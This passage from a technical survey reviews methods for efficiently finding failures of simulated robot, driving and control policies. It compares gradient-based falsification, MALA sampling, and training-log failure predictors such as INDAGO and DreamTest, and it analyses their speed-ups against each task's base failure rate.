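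| Search | Runs with a violation | Average simulations | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 |
| Random with descent | 50 of 50 | 87 | 15.8 |
| Annealing with descent | 50 of 50 | 62 | 13.1 |

Random search found no violations in about 30,000 simulations. If its runs were independent, the probability of a violation per simulation is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Random search would therefore need at least 10,000 simulations on average to find a violation, compared with 87 with the help of descent. Simulations took about twice as long in the runs with descent, so the advantage in time is roughly 60-fold.

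Part of this advantage may come from the shape of the signals, because descent can adjust them at every moment, whereas the random search may have used simpler ones. The violations were also slight, averaging −0.0018 and −0.0016 for the two combined methods in a pressure band 0.5 wide. Small values are expected because the search stops at the first violation, but a small error in the condenser model could make the violations disappear.

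### Sampling failures that are both plausible and severe

Descent follows one path to one failure, and nothing in it prefers likely configurations. Dawson and Fan draw many configurations from a distribution that favours both likely conditions and bad outcomes. With $p(x)$ as the operating distribution and $J(x)$ as a cost that is higher for worse episodes, their target density is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{J(x)}.$$

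Each extra unit of cost multiplies a configuration's weight by about 2.7. Seven extra units are enough to make up for being a thousand times less likely, and nothing limits this exchange, so extreme but implausible failures can dominate the samples. The version in *RADIUM* limits it with a failure threshold $J^*$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-[J^* - J(x)]_+}.$$

The difference $J^* - J(x)$ is a safety margin. The bracket leaves positive values unchanged and makes negative ones level off at −1. Each unit of positive margin therefore divides the weight by 2.7, while severity beyond the threshold multiplies it by at most 2.7.

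In the earlier toy case, a policy starts in one of four poses with probabilities 0.9, 0.0989, 0.001 and 0.0001, and it falls when it starts in either of the last two. Suppose the first two poses have margins of 8 and 5 and the failing poses are exactly at the threshold. The failing poses then make up 53% of the samples, compared with 0.11% under the operating distribution. The more likely failing pose still appears ten times as often as the other.

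The result depends on the units of the margin. If the same margins were expressed as 16 and 10, over 99% of samples would be failures. If they were measured as head heights in metres, a margin of 0.6 would reduce a pose's weight by less than half, and nearly all samples would be safe. The tester has to choose a scale that makes failures common enough to study without losing the influence of $p(x)$.

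Both studies use this sampling inside a repair loop that alternates between drawing failures of the current policies and drawing new policies that do well on those failures. Each round updates the failures because old ones stop being relevant as the policies change. *RADIUM* also raises the weight of the cost gradually from zero, so that the samples start out spread across the operating distribution. Dawson and Fan offer the same option but did not need it on any of their problems.

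### One step with and without the gradient

The samplers move through the configuration space in small random steps. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, proposes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\nabla \log q(x) + \eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is normal noise with variance $2\varepsilon$ in each direction. The gradient term combines a pull towards likely configurations and a pull towards lower margins. MALA then accepts the proposal with probability

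$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{q(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $g(x' \mid x)$ is the density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If it rejects the proposal, it stays at $x$. This rule corrects for the bias in the proposals, so over many steps the visited configurations follow $q$.

Random-walk Metropolis–Hastings is the same algorithm without the gradient term. It proposes $x' = x + \eta$ and accepts with probability $\min(1,\ q(x')/q(x))$. The proposal densities cancel from this ratio because a move from $x$ to $x'$ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse move.

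Suppose the toy humanoid's initial lean has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 5° in operation, and both samplers are at 10° with $\varepsilon = 1$. The operating distribution contributes −0.4 to the gradient and the margin contributes +1.33, so MALA drifts 0.93° towards failure. If the noise is −0.5° for both samplers, MALA proposes 10.43° and accepts it with probability 1. The random walk proposes 9.5°, which is further from failure, and accepts it with probability 0.62. Over many steps, both samplers will spend most of their time near 15°, where failures begin, but MALA will usually get there sooner.

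Both papers prove that MALA's number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of searched variables, provided the cost is smooth and the logarithm of the operating distribution curves more strongly than the cost outside some radius. The full bound in Dawson and Fan's appendix also contains the factor $e^{40LR^2}$, where $L$ measures how quickly the cost's gradient changes and $R$ is that radius. With $LR^2 = 1$, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so a tester can't use the theorem to decide how many episodes to run. Neither paper proves a corresponding lower bound for the random walk, and both note that rigid contact violates the smoothness condition.

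### Tasks, baselines and speed

The tasks vary widely in size, and only some of them involve a learned policy.

| Task | What the search varies | Numbers searched | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hiders | Paths of the hiders | 100 or 200 | Planned paths |
| Drone formation | Wind and radio links | 1,280 | Planned paths |
| Power grid | State of the transmission lines | 20 or 80 | Generator settings |
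| F-16 avoiding the ground | Initial altitude, two angles, two rotation rates | 5 | Neural network added to a standard controller |
| Arm pushing an object | Size, mass, friction and measurement errors | 7 | Neural network that plans the push |

The F-16 task is most similar to a search over a humanoid's starting poses. *RADIUM* repeats the first three tasks and adds four that use cameras. In these four, networks with 64,000 to 266,000 parameters drive on a highway, cross an intersection, fly a drone or locate an object to grasp.

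Dawson and Fan compared their sampling method with training on random conditions and with plain gradient descent on both the design and its failures. They checked each method's predicted failures against 100,000 random tests. On the formation and power-grid tasks, both baselines wrongly predicted that the repaired designs had no failures left. The sampling method predicted the worst outcomes both with and without gradients, so the improvement came from sampling rather than from the simulator's derivatives.

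Dawson and Fan report that MALA, which uses gradients, converged more than twice as fast as the random walk on the search and power-grid tasks, with a greater advantage on the larger versions. They are inconsistent about the drone formation task, first calling the two samplers similar and then listing it among the tasks where gradients helped. The curves show the cost of the repaired design on 100 random tests, so they measure the whole repair loop rather than the time to find a failure.

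The earlier paper estimated that computing a gradient made each run two to three times slower, so halving the number of rounds would save no time. The later timings in *RADIUM* imply that halving the rounds would save about a third of the time on the power grid and none on the search task.

On tasks without cameras, Dawson and colleagues found lower failure rates with gradient-based methods than with gradient-free ones, which included a black-box search called Learning to Collide. On tasks with cameras, plain gradient descent no longer did better than the black-box search, possibly because the renderer gave poor gradients. When one object comes out from behind another, pixels change abruptly, and the gradient can become very large. Both versions of *RADIUM* still produced policies with low failure rates, and the gradient version did better on some tasks. Its acceptance rule can reject the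 large steps that bad gradients cause.

*RADIUM* allowed every method the same number of samples rather than the same running time. On the driving and drone tasks, a sample with a gradient took 2.5 to 4.7 times as long as one without, so gradient-free methods could have drawn several times as many samples in the same time.

These experiments don't show how gradients perform on very rare failures. The highway policy failed in 4.4% of random simulations before repair, so random testing would find a first failure after about 23 episodes on average. Neither study reports the number of simulator calls to the first failure. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own simulator and renderer because they could not get gradients through an established driving simulator such as CARLA. A simpler simulator can produce failures that a real car would never have. Dawson and colleagues argue that the noise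 in each step helps the sampler avoid narrow failures of this kind, and they later tested some predicted failures on a small physical car.

### Four ways a gradient can mislead

The gradient at one point does not reveal a jump nearby. Suppose the humanoid's margin drops by 0.6 m within a hundredth of a degree of lean, because a foot slips, and is constant on either side of the drop. Over a one-degree range around the drop, the average slope is −0.6 m per degree. A tester who computes gradients at 20 random leans in that range has an 82% chance of missing the drop. All 20 gradients are then zero, and the tester could wrongly conclude from their agreement that lean does not affect the margin.

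*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that discontinuities bias the average of simulator gradients, no matter how many are averaged, while estimates based only on the outcomes of randomly varied episodes stay unbiased. Those estimates often vary more, so they need more episodes.

Long episodes cause a different problem, because the backward sweep multiplies by one matrix per step. In the toy humanoid, each step multiplies the effect of the initial lean by 1.1, which gives 1.33 after three steps, about 14,000 after 100 and $2 \times 10^{41}$ after 1,000. A real margin can't change by that much, so such a gradient describes only an extremely small neighbourhood of the starting pose. With a factor of 0.9, the gradient would vanish instead.

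Shu and colleagues measured how gradients diverge in a simulated chain of masses. When the chain bounced repeatedly between two walls, the spread among gradients from almost identical launches grew about 70-fold between step 40 and step 1,300. The spread did not grow when the chain hit a single wall and flew away. They also compared gradients computed at standard high precision with gradients computed at the lower precision common on graphics cards. The two pointed in nearly the same direction for 40 steps, but by step 320 the cosine of the angle between them was 0.48. The quantity being optimised barely differed between the two calculations, so a tester watching only the margin would not have noticed that the gradients disagreed.

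Some gradients are zero because the episode contains no information about the failure. In another of their experiments, five of 60 launch speeds were too slow to reach a wall, and the derivative of the contact energy was exactly zero for all five. The same can happen in a humanoid search. If the head is lowest at the first step, before the policy recovers, the margin doesn't depend on friction or motor strength, so the gradient for both is zero even if slightly less friction would cause a slip later.

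Finally, a correct gradient can lead to a local minimum above zero, as probably happened with the steam condenser. The usual remedy is restarts and random sampling. Local minima can also be sharp, so that a counterexample depends on the simulator's exact contact settings. Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that training policies with simulator gradients also leads to sharp minima. Their gradient-trained policy for a simulated four-legged robot reached higher rewards than one trained with PPO, but its rewards fell faster when contact stiffness and damping changed. This is a good reason to include both parameters when searching for failures of such a policy.

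### Progress in 2025 and 2026

*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) traces many gradient errors to simulators that model contact as a stiff spring and take time steps too long to follow it. Shorter steps around each contact make the gradient more accurate. The paper also adds artificial contact forces, but only in the gradient calculation, so the simulated motion stays realistic. These forces make the gradient inexact, but this does little harm in a failure search because the next episode shows whether the proposed configuration fails.

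*Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) points out that shorter steps increase the computation and lengthen the chain of matrices, so gradients can again explode or vanish. It instead smooths the gradients by random sampling in a small neighbourhood.

*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) combines simulator gradients with estimates from randomly varied episodes, giving each estimate a weight that falls as its variance rises. If the simulator gradient has a variance of 1 and the other estimate a variance of 9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. This worked well on standard robot-control tasks without any test for discontinuities, which suggests that noisy gradients were a bigger problem there than biased ones. The method is weak in cases like the foot-slip example, where the 20 identical zeros have no measured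 variance and would get all the weight.

Contact and long episodes remain difficult. Shu and colleagues found substantial evidence that derivative-free methods can beat correct simulator gradients. They also found that a poor gradient can be good enough. In one fitting problem, two versions of the gradient pointed in clearly different directions, but the optimisation ended equally well with either.

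This recent evidence comes from training policies and fitting physical parameters, not from searching for failures. One of the most successful remedies, often used in training, is to cut an episode into short windows and compute the gradient within each, but this does not carry over to searching initial states. If a humanoid falls at step 400 and the window covers the last 32 steps, the gradient can show which late push would have made the fall worse, but not how the starting pose affected it, because the chain of matrices stops at step 368.

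## Experiments that learn from failures recorded during training

A developer who has just trained a policy can also use the training log, which records the episodes in which earlier versions of the policy failed. This requires no access to the simulator's internals. Uesato and colleagues learned from such a log, which let their search find a humanoid fall in a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Later studies have built on the idea, but with policies that fail far more often.

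### A failure predictor trained on weaker versions

The finished humanoid policy falls too rarely for a predictor to learn from its falls alone. If learning takes about 100 falls, the finished policy would need 11 million episodes to produce them, while an earlier version that falls once in 100 episodes would need 10,000.

The training run supplied two kinds of weaker policy: earlier versions with less practice, and copies that acted with random noise added to their commands, a common way to make a policy try new actions. The predictor learns to estimate the probability of a fall from each logged episode's starting pose, stage of training and amount of noise. Uesato and colleagues left out episodes from the beginning of training, when the policy fell very often, because those falls reveal little about which poses are difficult.

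For the humanoid, the predictor compares a pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log. A small neural network learns what counts as similar and gives each logged pose $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is close to 1 for a near match and close to 0 for a distant one. The estimate is

$$f(x) = \frac{b + \sum_{\text{falls}} w_i}{2b + \sum_{\text{all}} w_i},$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. Take $b = 1$ and three logged poses with a weight of 0.9, two of which led to falls, while the other 29 have weights near zero. The estimate is 2.8/4.7, or about 0.60. If nothing in the log resembles the pose, all the weights are near zero and the estimate is 0.5. Unfamiliar poses therefore get a high rating, and the search will try some of them.

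### Draw many, run one

The search draws 10,000 starting poses from the operating distribution, rates them all and runs one episode from the pose with the highest rating. If the humanoid stays up, the search repeats the process with 10,000 new poses until it finds a fall.

A learned predictor may be wrong about its top-rated pose, so a search that kept rerunning that pose might never find a fall, although rerunning it would be best with a perfect predictor. Drawing new poses from the operating distribution reduces this risk and prevents the search from testing poses that the distribution rules out.

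The number of draws limits how many episodes the search can save. The policy's failure probability from the chosen pose can't exceed the sum of its failure probabilities from all $n$ drawn poses, and that sum averages $np$, where $p$ is the policy's overall failure probability. The search therefore needs at least $1/(np)$ episodes on average, however good the predictor is. The table compares this limit, calculated from the median failure rates, with the results of Uesato and colleagues for different numbers of draws.

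| Task | Draws per episode | Median episodes to a failure | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 110 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 11 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 10 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |

With 1,000 draws, the humanoid predictor comes close to the limit, so it is good at picking out the most dangerous thousandth of poses. It is worse at ranking the poses within that group, and the gap to the limit grows to a factor of ten with 100,000 draws.

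Drawing more poses saves simulator calls but not necessarily time. If scoring 10,000 poses accounts for the extra 8.5 seconds that each guided episode took, scoring 100,000 would take about 85 seconds per episode. The 11 episodes would then take about 16 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the 33 episodes.

### The structure that early and late failures must share

The method works only if the finished policy fails in roughly the same places as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

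$$f_*(x, \theta) = g_*(x)\,h_*(\theta).$$

Here $g_*(x)$ is the difficulty of configuration $x$, and $h_*(\theta)$ is the weakness of policy version $\theta$. Suppose a deep backward lean has difficulty 0.8 and a slight forward lean has difficulty 0.1. An early version with weakness 0.5 falls 40% of the time from the backward lean and 5% of the time from the forward lean. A late version with weakness 0.001 falls 0.08% and 0.01% of the time. Both probabilities are 500 times smaller, but the backward lean is still eight times as likely as the forward lean to cause a fall.

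The search uses only the ordering of poses by predicted probability of a fall, so a predictor that overestimates every probability for the late version by the same factor still selects the same pose. If learning which poses are difficult takes a fixed number of falls, the predictor also learns this 500 times faster from the early version than from the late one.

The ordering can change during training, though. Suppose the policy learns to recover from backward leans but keeps a weakness for a twisted hip, which was never among the main causes of early falls. A predictor that learned only pose difficulty would keep proposing backward leans. But the predictor also receives the stage of training, so it can learn that backward leans have become safer if the log contains enough late falls. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished policy's failures look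 nothing like the earlier ones.

### Why they did not use the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is a standard technique for finding rare events. It runs a batch of configurations, keeps the worst-scoring tenth or so, fits a probability distribution to them and draws the next batch from it. After several rounds, the distribution concentrates on failures.

With pass/fail outcomes, the method usually learns nothing from the first round. A batch of 1,000 humanoid episodes has less than a 1% chance of containing a fall, and without a fall, every episode has the same score. Uesato and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it would find too few falls to fit a useful distribution.

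This argument depends on their choice of signal. A graded margin, such as the lowest head height, would let the method keep the tenth of episodes that came closest to a fall, even if none ended in one. Ideally, each round would reach a level ten times rarer than the last, so five rounds of 1,000 episodes would reach events with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, close to the humanoid's failure rate. Those 5,000 episodes are many more than 33, but the method needs no training log, so an outside tester could use it. The calculation assumes that selecting for low head heights leads towards real falls, which may not hold for a policy that bends its knees to recover. Uesato and colleagues did not test this alternative.

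### What the predictor saved

The gain was similar for all five humanoid policies. The guided search needed 19 to 56 episodes to find a failure, while random testing needed 60,000 to 180,000. In the Driving task, a policy steers around a simulated racetrack whose shape depends on 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The guided search reduced the median for this task from 1,000 episodes to 5.

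For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of episodes 3,100-fold but the time only 61-fold. On Driving, it reduced the time 27-fold, from 2.7 hours to about six minutes. The tester trains the predictor only once, so the advantage grows with each further failure. At the same rates, finding ten humanoid falls would take 770 hours by random testing and a little over two hours with the predictor, a reduction of about 355-fold, although those ten falls might be very similar.

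Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training, most recent first. Finding a fall this way took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid, 11 times fewer than random testing but about 300 times more than the predictor. So most of the predictor's gain came from generalising to new poses. For one of the five policies, none of the recorded poses still caused a fall, so the search went back to random testing.

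Replay also found no failures on Driving. The researchers had trained that policy on unusually sharp bends, so fewer than 20 of the tracks that caused failures during training could occur under the operating distribution, and the finished policy handled all of those.

### Searching the predictor's ratings

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used a predictor to improve a configuration step by step, rather than simply drawing configurations at random and keeping the one with the best rating. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on starting configurations and their outcomes. It then uses hill climbing or a genetic algorithm to search for configurations that the network rates better, and runs only the final one in the simulator.

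INDAGO can start its search from a configuration that failed during training. The policy may since have learned to handle it, but a small change can still cause a failure. In Biagiola and Tonella's example, a car once failed to park beside another vehicle and now succeeds, but it might fail again if it starts facing the opposite way.

INDAGO calculates how the predictor network's rating responds to each number in the configuration. It then changes the number with the strongest effect, in the direction that raises the rating. It computes this gradient through the predictor rather than the simulator, so the method works with any simulator, but the changes it chooses may reflect errors in the predictor.

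The experiments covered a parking task, a walking humanoid and a car that drives from camera images. Each method proposed 100 configurations and had 5 seconds to find each one, or 30 seconds in the driving task. The humanoid and driving simulators are partly random, so the researchers ran each configuration in those two tasks ten times and counted it as a failure only if more than half the runs failed. The table shows the average number of failing configurations over ten repeats of the experiment.

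| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draws ranked by predictor, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that hill climbing found 50% more failures than ranked random draws, which matches the rounded averages of 9 and 6 across the three tasks. In the parking task, hill climbing had no advantage. The genetic algorithm found more failures than hill climbing, but its failures in the driving task were less varied. On a scale from 0% (all failures show the same behaviour) to 100% (failures are spread evenly over the behaviours found), the genetic algorithm's 42 driving failures scored 13% and hill climbing's 11 scored 87%.

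The gain on the humanoid is far smaller than the 3,100-fold gain Uesato and colleagues reported. The two studies use different policies and tasks and count failures differently, and the INDAGO predictor had only 270 recorded humanoid failures to learn from after Biagiola and Tonella removed the earliest episodes. Random testing also found about one failure per 100 configurations, so no search could have improved on it by more than about 100-fold.

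To check that the failures were avoidable, the researchers continued training each policy on them, and every policy learned to succeed. They conclude that such failures could realistically happen in use. As with MDPFuzz, however, a configuration may be solvable but still unlikely to occur.

### Replacing pass and fail with a margin

Biagiola and Tonella also trained policies in easier settings, so that replaying old failures would no longer work well. They then compared the pass/fail network with one that predicts a graded margin. For the humanoid, the margin was how close the body's height came to the limits that define a fall. For the car, it was the distance from the centre of the road. For parking, it was the episode's length, on the assumption that a slow success was nearly a failure. Both networks guided hill climbing from random starting configurations.

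The margin raised the number of failures per 100 configurations from 3 to 12 on the humanoid and from 3 to 10 in driving, but the number stayed at 3 in parking. Replaying training failures found 1 on the humanoid, 2 in driving and 1 in parking.

The researchers introduced the margin for cases with few training failures. That rationale fits the driving task, which had only 13. The humanoid task had 318, so scarcity can't explain its improvement. More likely, the network also learned from near misses which poses were difficult.

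A later comparison by Xu and colleagues does not support a general advantage for margins. On a similar humanoid task, they ranked a pool of candidate poses with each kind of network, averaging the ratings of ten copies. The margin network found 14.5 new failures in 50 simulator runs, and the pass/fail network found 14.3.

### Asking for different failures

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended INDAGO to look for variety as well. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, gives each configuration one score for its predicted chance of failure and another for its distance from configurations already selected.

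Suppose four candidates have these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Predicted failure | Distance from earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 |

B beats D on both scores, so the search discards D. None of the remaining three beats another on both. A search for failures alone would choose A, which almost repeats an earlier choice. INDAGO-Nexus can instead choose B, which scores slightly lower on predicted failure but adds much more variety.

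Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO-Nexus and INDAGO's genetic algorithm 50 times each on the same three tasks. They grouped failures by how the policy behaved and counted each group as one kind. In parking, the median number of failures fell from 14.5 with INDAGO to 10 with INDAGO-Nexus, but the number of kinds rose from 5 to 7. In driving, the number of kinds rose from 3 to 5.5, although it varied widely between runs. On the humanoid, both tools found a median of one kind. INDAGO-Nexus found one failure there and INDAGO found two, so there was little variety to gain.

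They also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure sooner, by 18% in parking, 36% on the humanoid and 67% in driving. These differences may have more to do with when each search stops than with how well it searches. INDAGO works on each configuration until a time limit, while INDAGO-Nexus can stop when it no longer makes progress. On the humanoid, INDAGO's times to first failure were almost identical across 50 runs (median 150.5, interquartile range 0.01), which suggests that the time limit determined them. The driving times may also reflect differences in hardware, because the researchers ran some of the driving set-ups on a second, considerably faster computer and don't say which ones.

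### Imagining the episode

INDAGO trains its predictor only on each episode's starting configuration and outcome, although the policy's training also produces a record of every step in between. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, uses those records to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode would unfold from any proposed configuration without running the simulator.

A first network turns the configuration into an internal summary of the opening situation. At each imagined step, the model predicts the policy's next action from this summary and then updates the summary. It has learned to imitate the policy's actions from the log, so it runs without the real policy. It also estimates the chance that the episode ends at that step and the chance that such an ending is a failure. Some of the updates are random, so the model can generate several different episodes from the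 same configuration.

DreamTest combines these estimates into one rating:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}.$$

$K$ is the number of imagined episodes, $e_{k,t}$ is the probability that episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the estimated probability that an ending at that step is a failure. Suppose an imagined humanoid episode could end at three moments, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and failure estimates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. Its rating is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.50. Because the model trains on extra copies of failed episodes, this rating is not a reliable probability, but it can still rank configurations.

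### Fifty simulator calls on three tasks

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on parking, the humanoid and camera-based driving in the DonkeyCar simulator. Each method proposed 50 configurations, and the researchers ran each configuration once in the simulator. They repeated every experiment ten times and counted only new failures.

The experiments combined each predictor with up to three searches: ranking 3,000 random candidates, a genetic algorithm, and hill climbing. The genetic algorithm and hill climbing started from recorded failures. The table compares the best combination that used DreamTest with the best that used another predictor. Every combination in the table averaged the ratings of ten separately trained models.

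| Task | DreamTest | Best other predictor | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% | 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | 0.005 |

The humanoid gain is not statistically significant, since a difference at least this large would appear in about one comparison in ten if the two methods were equally good. With a single model instead of ten, DreamTest's best result was 12.7 new humanoid failures. The paper's text gives 10.8 for the strongest single competitor, but its results table lists 11.7, which reduces the gain to about 9%. Averaging ten models therefore increased the number of humanoid failures found more than replacing the older predictors with a world model did.

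Imagining the episode also made little difference to prediction on the humanoid. Xu and colleagues compared the full world model with a simple classifier that used the model's internal summary of the starting configuration but imagined no steps. They scored how well each predictor ranked failures above passes, with 1 for a perfect ranking and a score equal to the failure rate for a random one. On the humanoid, the full model scored 0.210 and the classifier scored 0.205. On DonkeyCar, the scores were 0.393 and 0.177. The researchers suggest that the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls, while the car's outcome depends on how it handles a sequence of bends.

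No single search worked best on all tasks. Hill climbing found the most new failures in parking, and ranking found the most on DonkeyCar. DreamTest with a genetic algorithm found only 3.8 new failures on DonkeyCar, while a simpler predictor of the margin found 6.7.

### When random testing would be quicker

The finished humanoid policy failed from 6.6% of the logged starting poses, so random testing would find a first failure after about 15 episodes on average. Across all tasks and searches, DreamTest's median ranged from 1.5 to 12.5 episodes. Xu and colleagues note that most guided methods found a humanoid failure within the first few episodes.

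At that failure rate, about 330 random episodes would produce as many failures as DreamTest found in 50. If each took 2.5 seconds, as in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, running them all would take about 14 minutes. Training one of DreamTest's ten humanoid models took about 20 minutes. DreamTest would save time only with a slower simulator, a physical robot or a policy that fails less often.

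The DonkeyCar results contain an unexplained discrepancy. The finished policy failed on 12.8% of the logged roads that the researchers reran. At that rate, 50 random tests would produce about six failures, but random testing in the search experiment found fewer than one on average. The logged roads may have been harder than the randomly generated ones. DreamTest's 12.2 failures are about twice the number expected from random testing at the 12.8% rate, but more than 12 times the number it actually found.

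### Outcomes that no longer hold

Xu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for judging predictors by outcomes recorded during training. A policy that failed from a pose halfway through training may succeed from it by the end. When they reran 10,658 logged humanoid configurations with the finished policy, 845 outcomes (7.9%) changed.

That percentage understates the problem for the recorded failures. About 740 of the humanoid configurations (7%) had failed in the log, and 439 of these, nearly 60%, now passed. The proportion was about the same in parking and 38% on DonkeyCar.

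Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a pose that causes a fall half the time can produce different outcomes in two runs of the same policy. If chance were the only cause, changes from failure to pass and from pass to failure would be about equally common. On the humanoid, 439 outcomes changed from failure to pass and 406 from pass to failure. This is consistent with chance alone, although a policy that had lost some weaknesses and gained others would give a similar result. In parking, 71 outcomes changed from failure to pass and only 20 the other way, which suggests real improvement. Running each configuration several times with the finished policy would help separate chance from the effects of training. Xu and colleagues ran each one once and acknowledge that such outcomes are noisy.

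Using the new outcomes did not change which predictor came first. On the humanoid, DreamTest's ranking score fell from 0.210 to 0.198 and the runner-up's from 0.178 to 0.177. The criticism also applies only to measures of prediction accuracy. Biagiola and Tonella counted failures by running the finished policy, so outdated outcomes could have misdirected INDAGO's search but could not have inflated its failure count.

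### Failures the developer already had

The second criticism is that earlier studies counted recorded failures as discoveries, even though a search that starts from them can return them unchanged. With DreamTest's ratings, the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 DonkeyCar runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of recorded ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictor was accurate enough to keep the search close to a known failure, while the less consistent ratings of weaker predictors let it move away.

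The same problem may have inflated INDAGO's count of 42 driving failures, because its genetic algorithm also started from recorded failures. In the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella found that replaying the recorded failures exposed 31 failures, compared with 27 for their genetic algorithm. Replay is useful for checking whether known faults remain, but a search should be able to find failures that are not in the log.

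Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure as new only if its configuration differs from every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. This rule is lenient, because turning one humanoid joint by 0.001 radians is enough to make a failure count as new. They also group failures by behaviour, which is a stricter check. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found 3.8 new failures per run, which covered an average of only 1.1 kinds of behaviour, while ranking random candidates found 12.2, which covered 4.8.

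## How the approaches compare in simulator calls

In the experiments described so far, the reported savings in simulator calls range from none to 3,100-fold. The table below compares examples from each family. It also includes Prior Random Testing, which Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tried on four tasks in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. This method starts with the configurations the tester expects to be hardest and does not use the results of earlier runs.

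| Approach and task | Numbers searched | Signal | Access needed | Calls and result | Random testing | Base failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization, reaching arm (Ghosh and colleagues) | 6 | Margin of each part | Black box | 200, most counterexamples | No failure in 3 of 10 searches | About 0.6% |
| CMA-MAE, Cassie on rough terrain (Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues) | 64 | Five penalties | Black box | 4 million, 930 terrains | Not tested | Not reported |
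| CMA-ES, rotated objects, $\pi_{0.5}$ (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | Change in actions, pass/fail | Policy's actions | 500 samples, scenes with 86% failures | 35% failures | 35% |
| Reward-guided fuzzing, lunar lander (Mazouni and Gotlieb) | 2 | Reward | Black box | 5,000, tied with random | Tied | About 0.5% |
| Descent with annealing, steam condenser (Yaghoubi and Fainekos) | Whole input signal | Margin and gradient | Linear approximations of the system | 62 to first violation | None in about 30,000 | Below 0.01% |
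| Failure predictor, humanoid (Uesato and colleagues) | Standing pose | Pass/fail | Training log | 33 to first failure | 110,000 | 0.0009% |
| Failure predictor, racetrack (Uesato and colleagues) | 12 | Pass/fail | Training log | 5 to first failure | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| World model, humanoid (Xu and colleagues) | 47 | Pass/fail, step records | Training log | 50, 21.5 new failures | About 3 expected in 50 | 6.6% |
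| Prior Random Testing, humanoid (Lin and colleagues) | 47 | None | Guess about difficulty | 525 to first failure | 1,261 | 0.11% |

The base failure rate, the share of random tests that fail, varies by a factor of almost 40,000 across these experiments, more than any other column.

### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

Let $p$ be the base failure rate and $q$ the share of a search's own calls that end in failure. The search then finds failures faster than random testing by a factor of

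$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{q}{p}.$$

In the humanoid experiment by Uesato and colleagues, $q$ was only about 3%, but the base rate $p$ was 1 in 110,000, so the speed-up $q/p$ was in the thousands. In the humanoid experiment by Xu and colleagues, 21.5 of 50 calls produced a new failure, so $q$ was 43%, but $p$ was 6.6% and the speed-up was only about 6.5. Xu and colleagues' calls were 14 times as likely to cause a failure, but their speed-up was almost 500 times smaller because $p$ was much higher.

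No search could have gained much more on that second task. Fifty random calls find about 3 failures, and a search can find at most 50 in the same number of calls, a gain of about 15-fold. A 3,100-fold gain is possible only if the policy fails in at most one of every 3,100 random tests.

These results don't establish which predictor is better. The more reliable policy fails from only one in 110,000 poses, which makes its failures much harder to find, so the world model might have had a far lower hit rate on that policy.

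The base rate also depends on how the tester sets up the task. Xu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both search 47 joint values of a MuJoCo humanoid. Xu and colleagues let each value differ from the reference pose by up to 0.03 and require the robot to stay up for 300 steps, while Lin and colleagues allow 0.01 and require 1,000 steps. The two studies also test different policies. The failure rate is 6.6% in Xu and colleagues' study and 0.11% in Lin and colleagues', so the largest possible speed-ups are about 15-fold and 890-fold, respectively.

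### Costs that the call count leaves out

The 33 calls in the study by Uesato and colleagues exclude the 300,000 episodes of policy training that supplied the predictor's data. A tester who had to repeat that training would need about 300,033 episodes to find one fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The guided search would need fewer total episodes only at the third fall, with about 300,099 compared with 330,000 for random testing.

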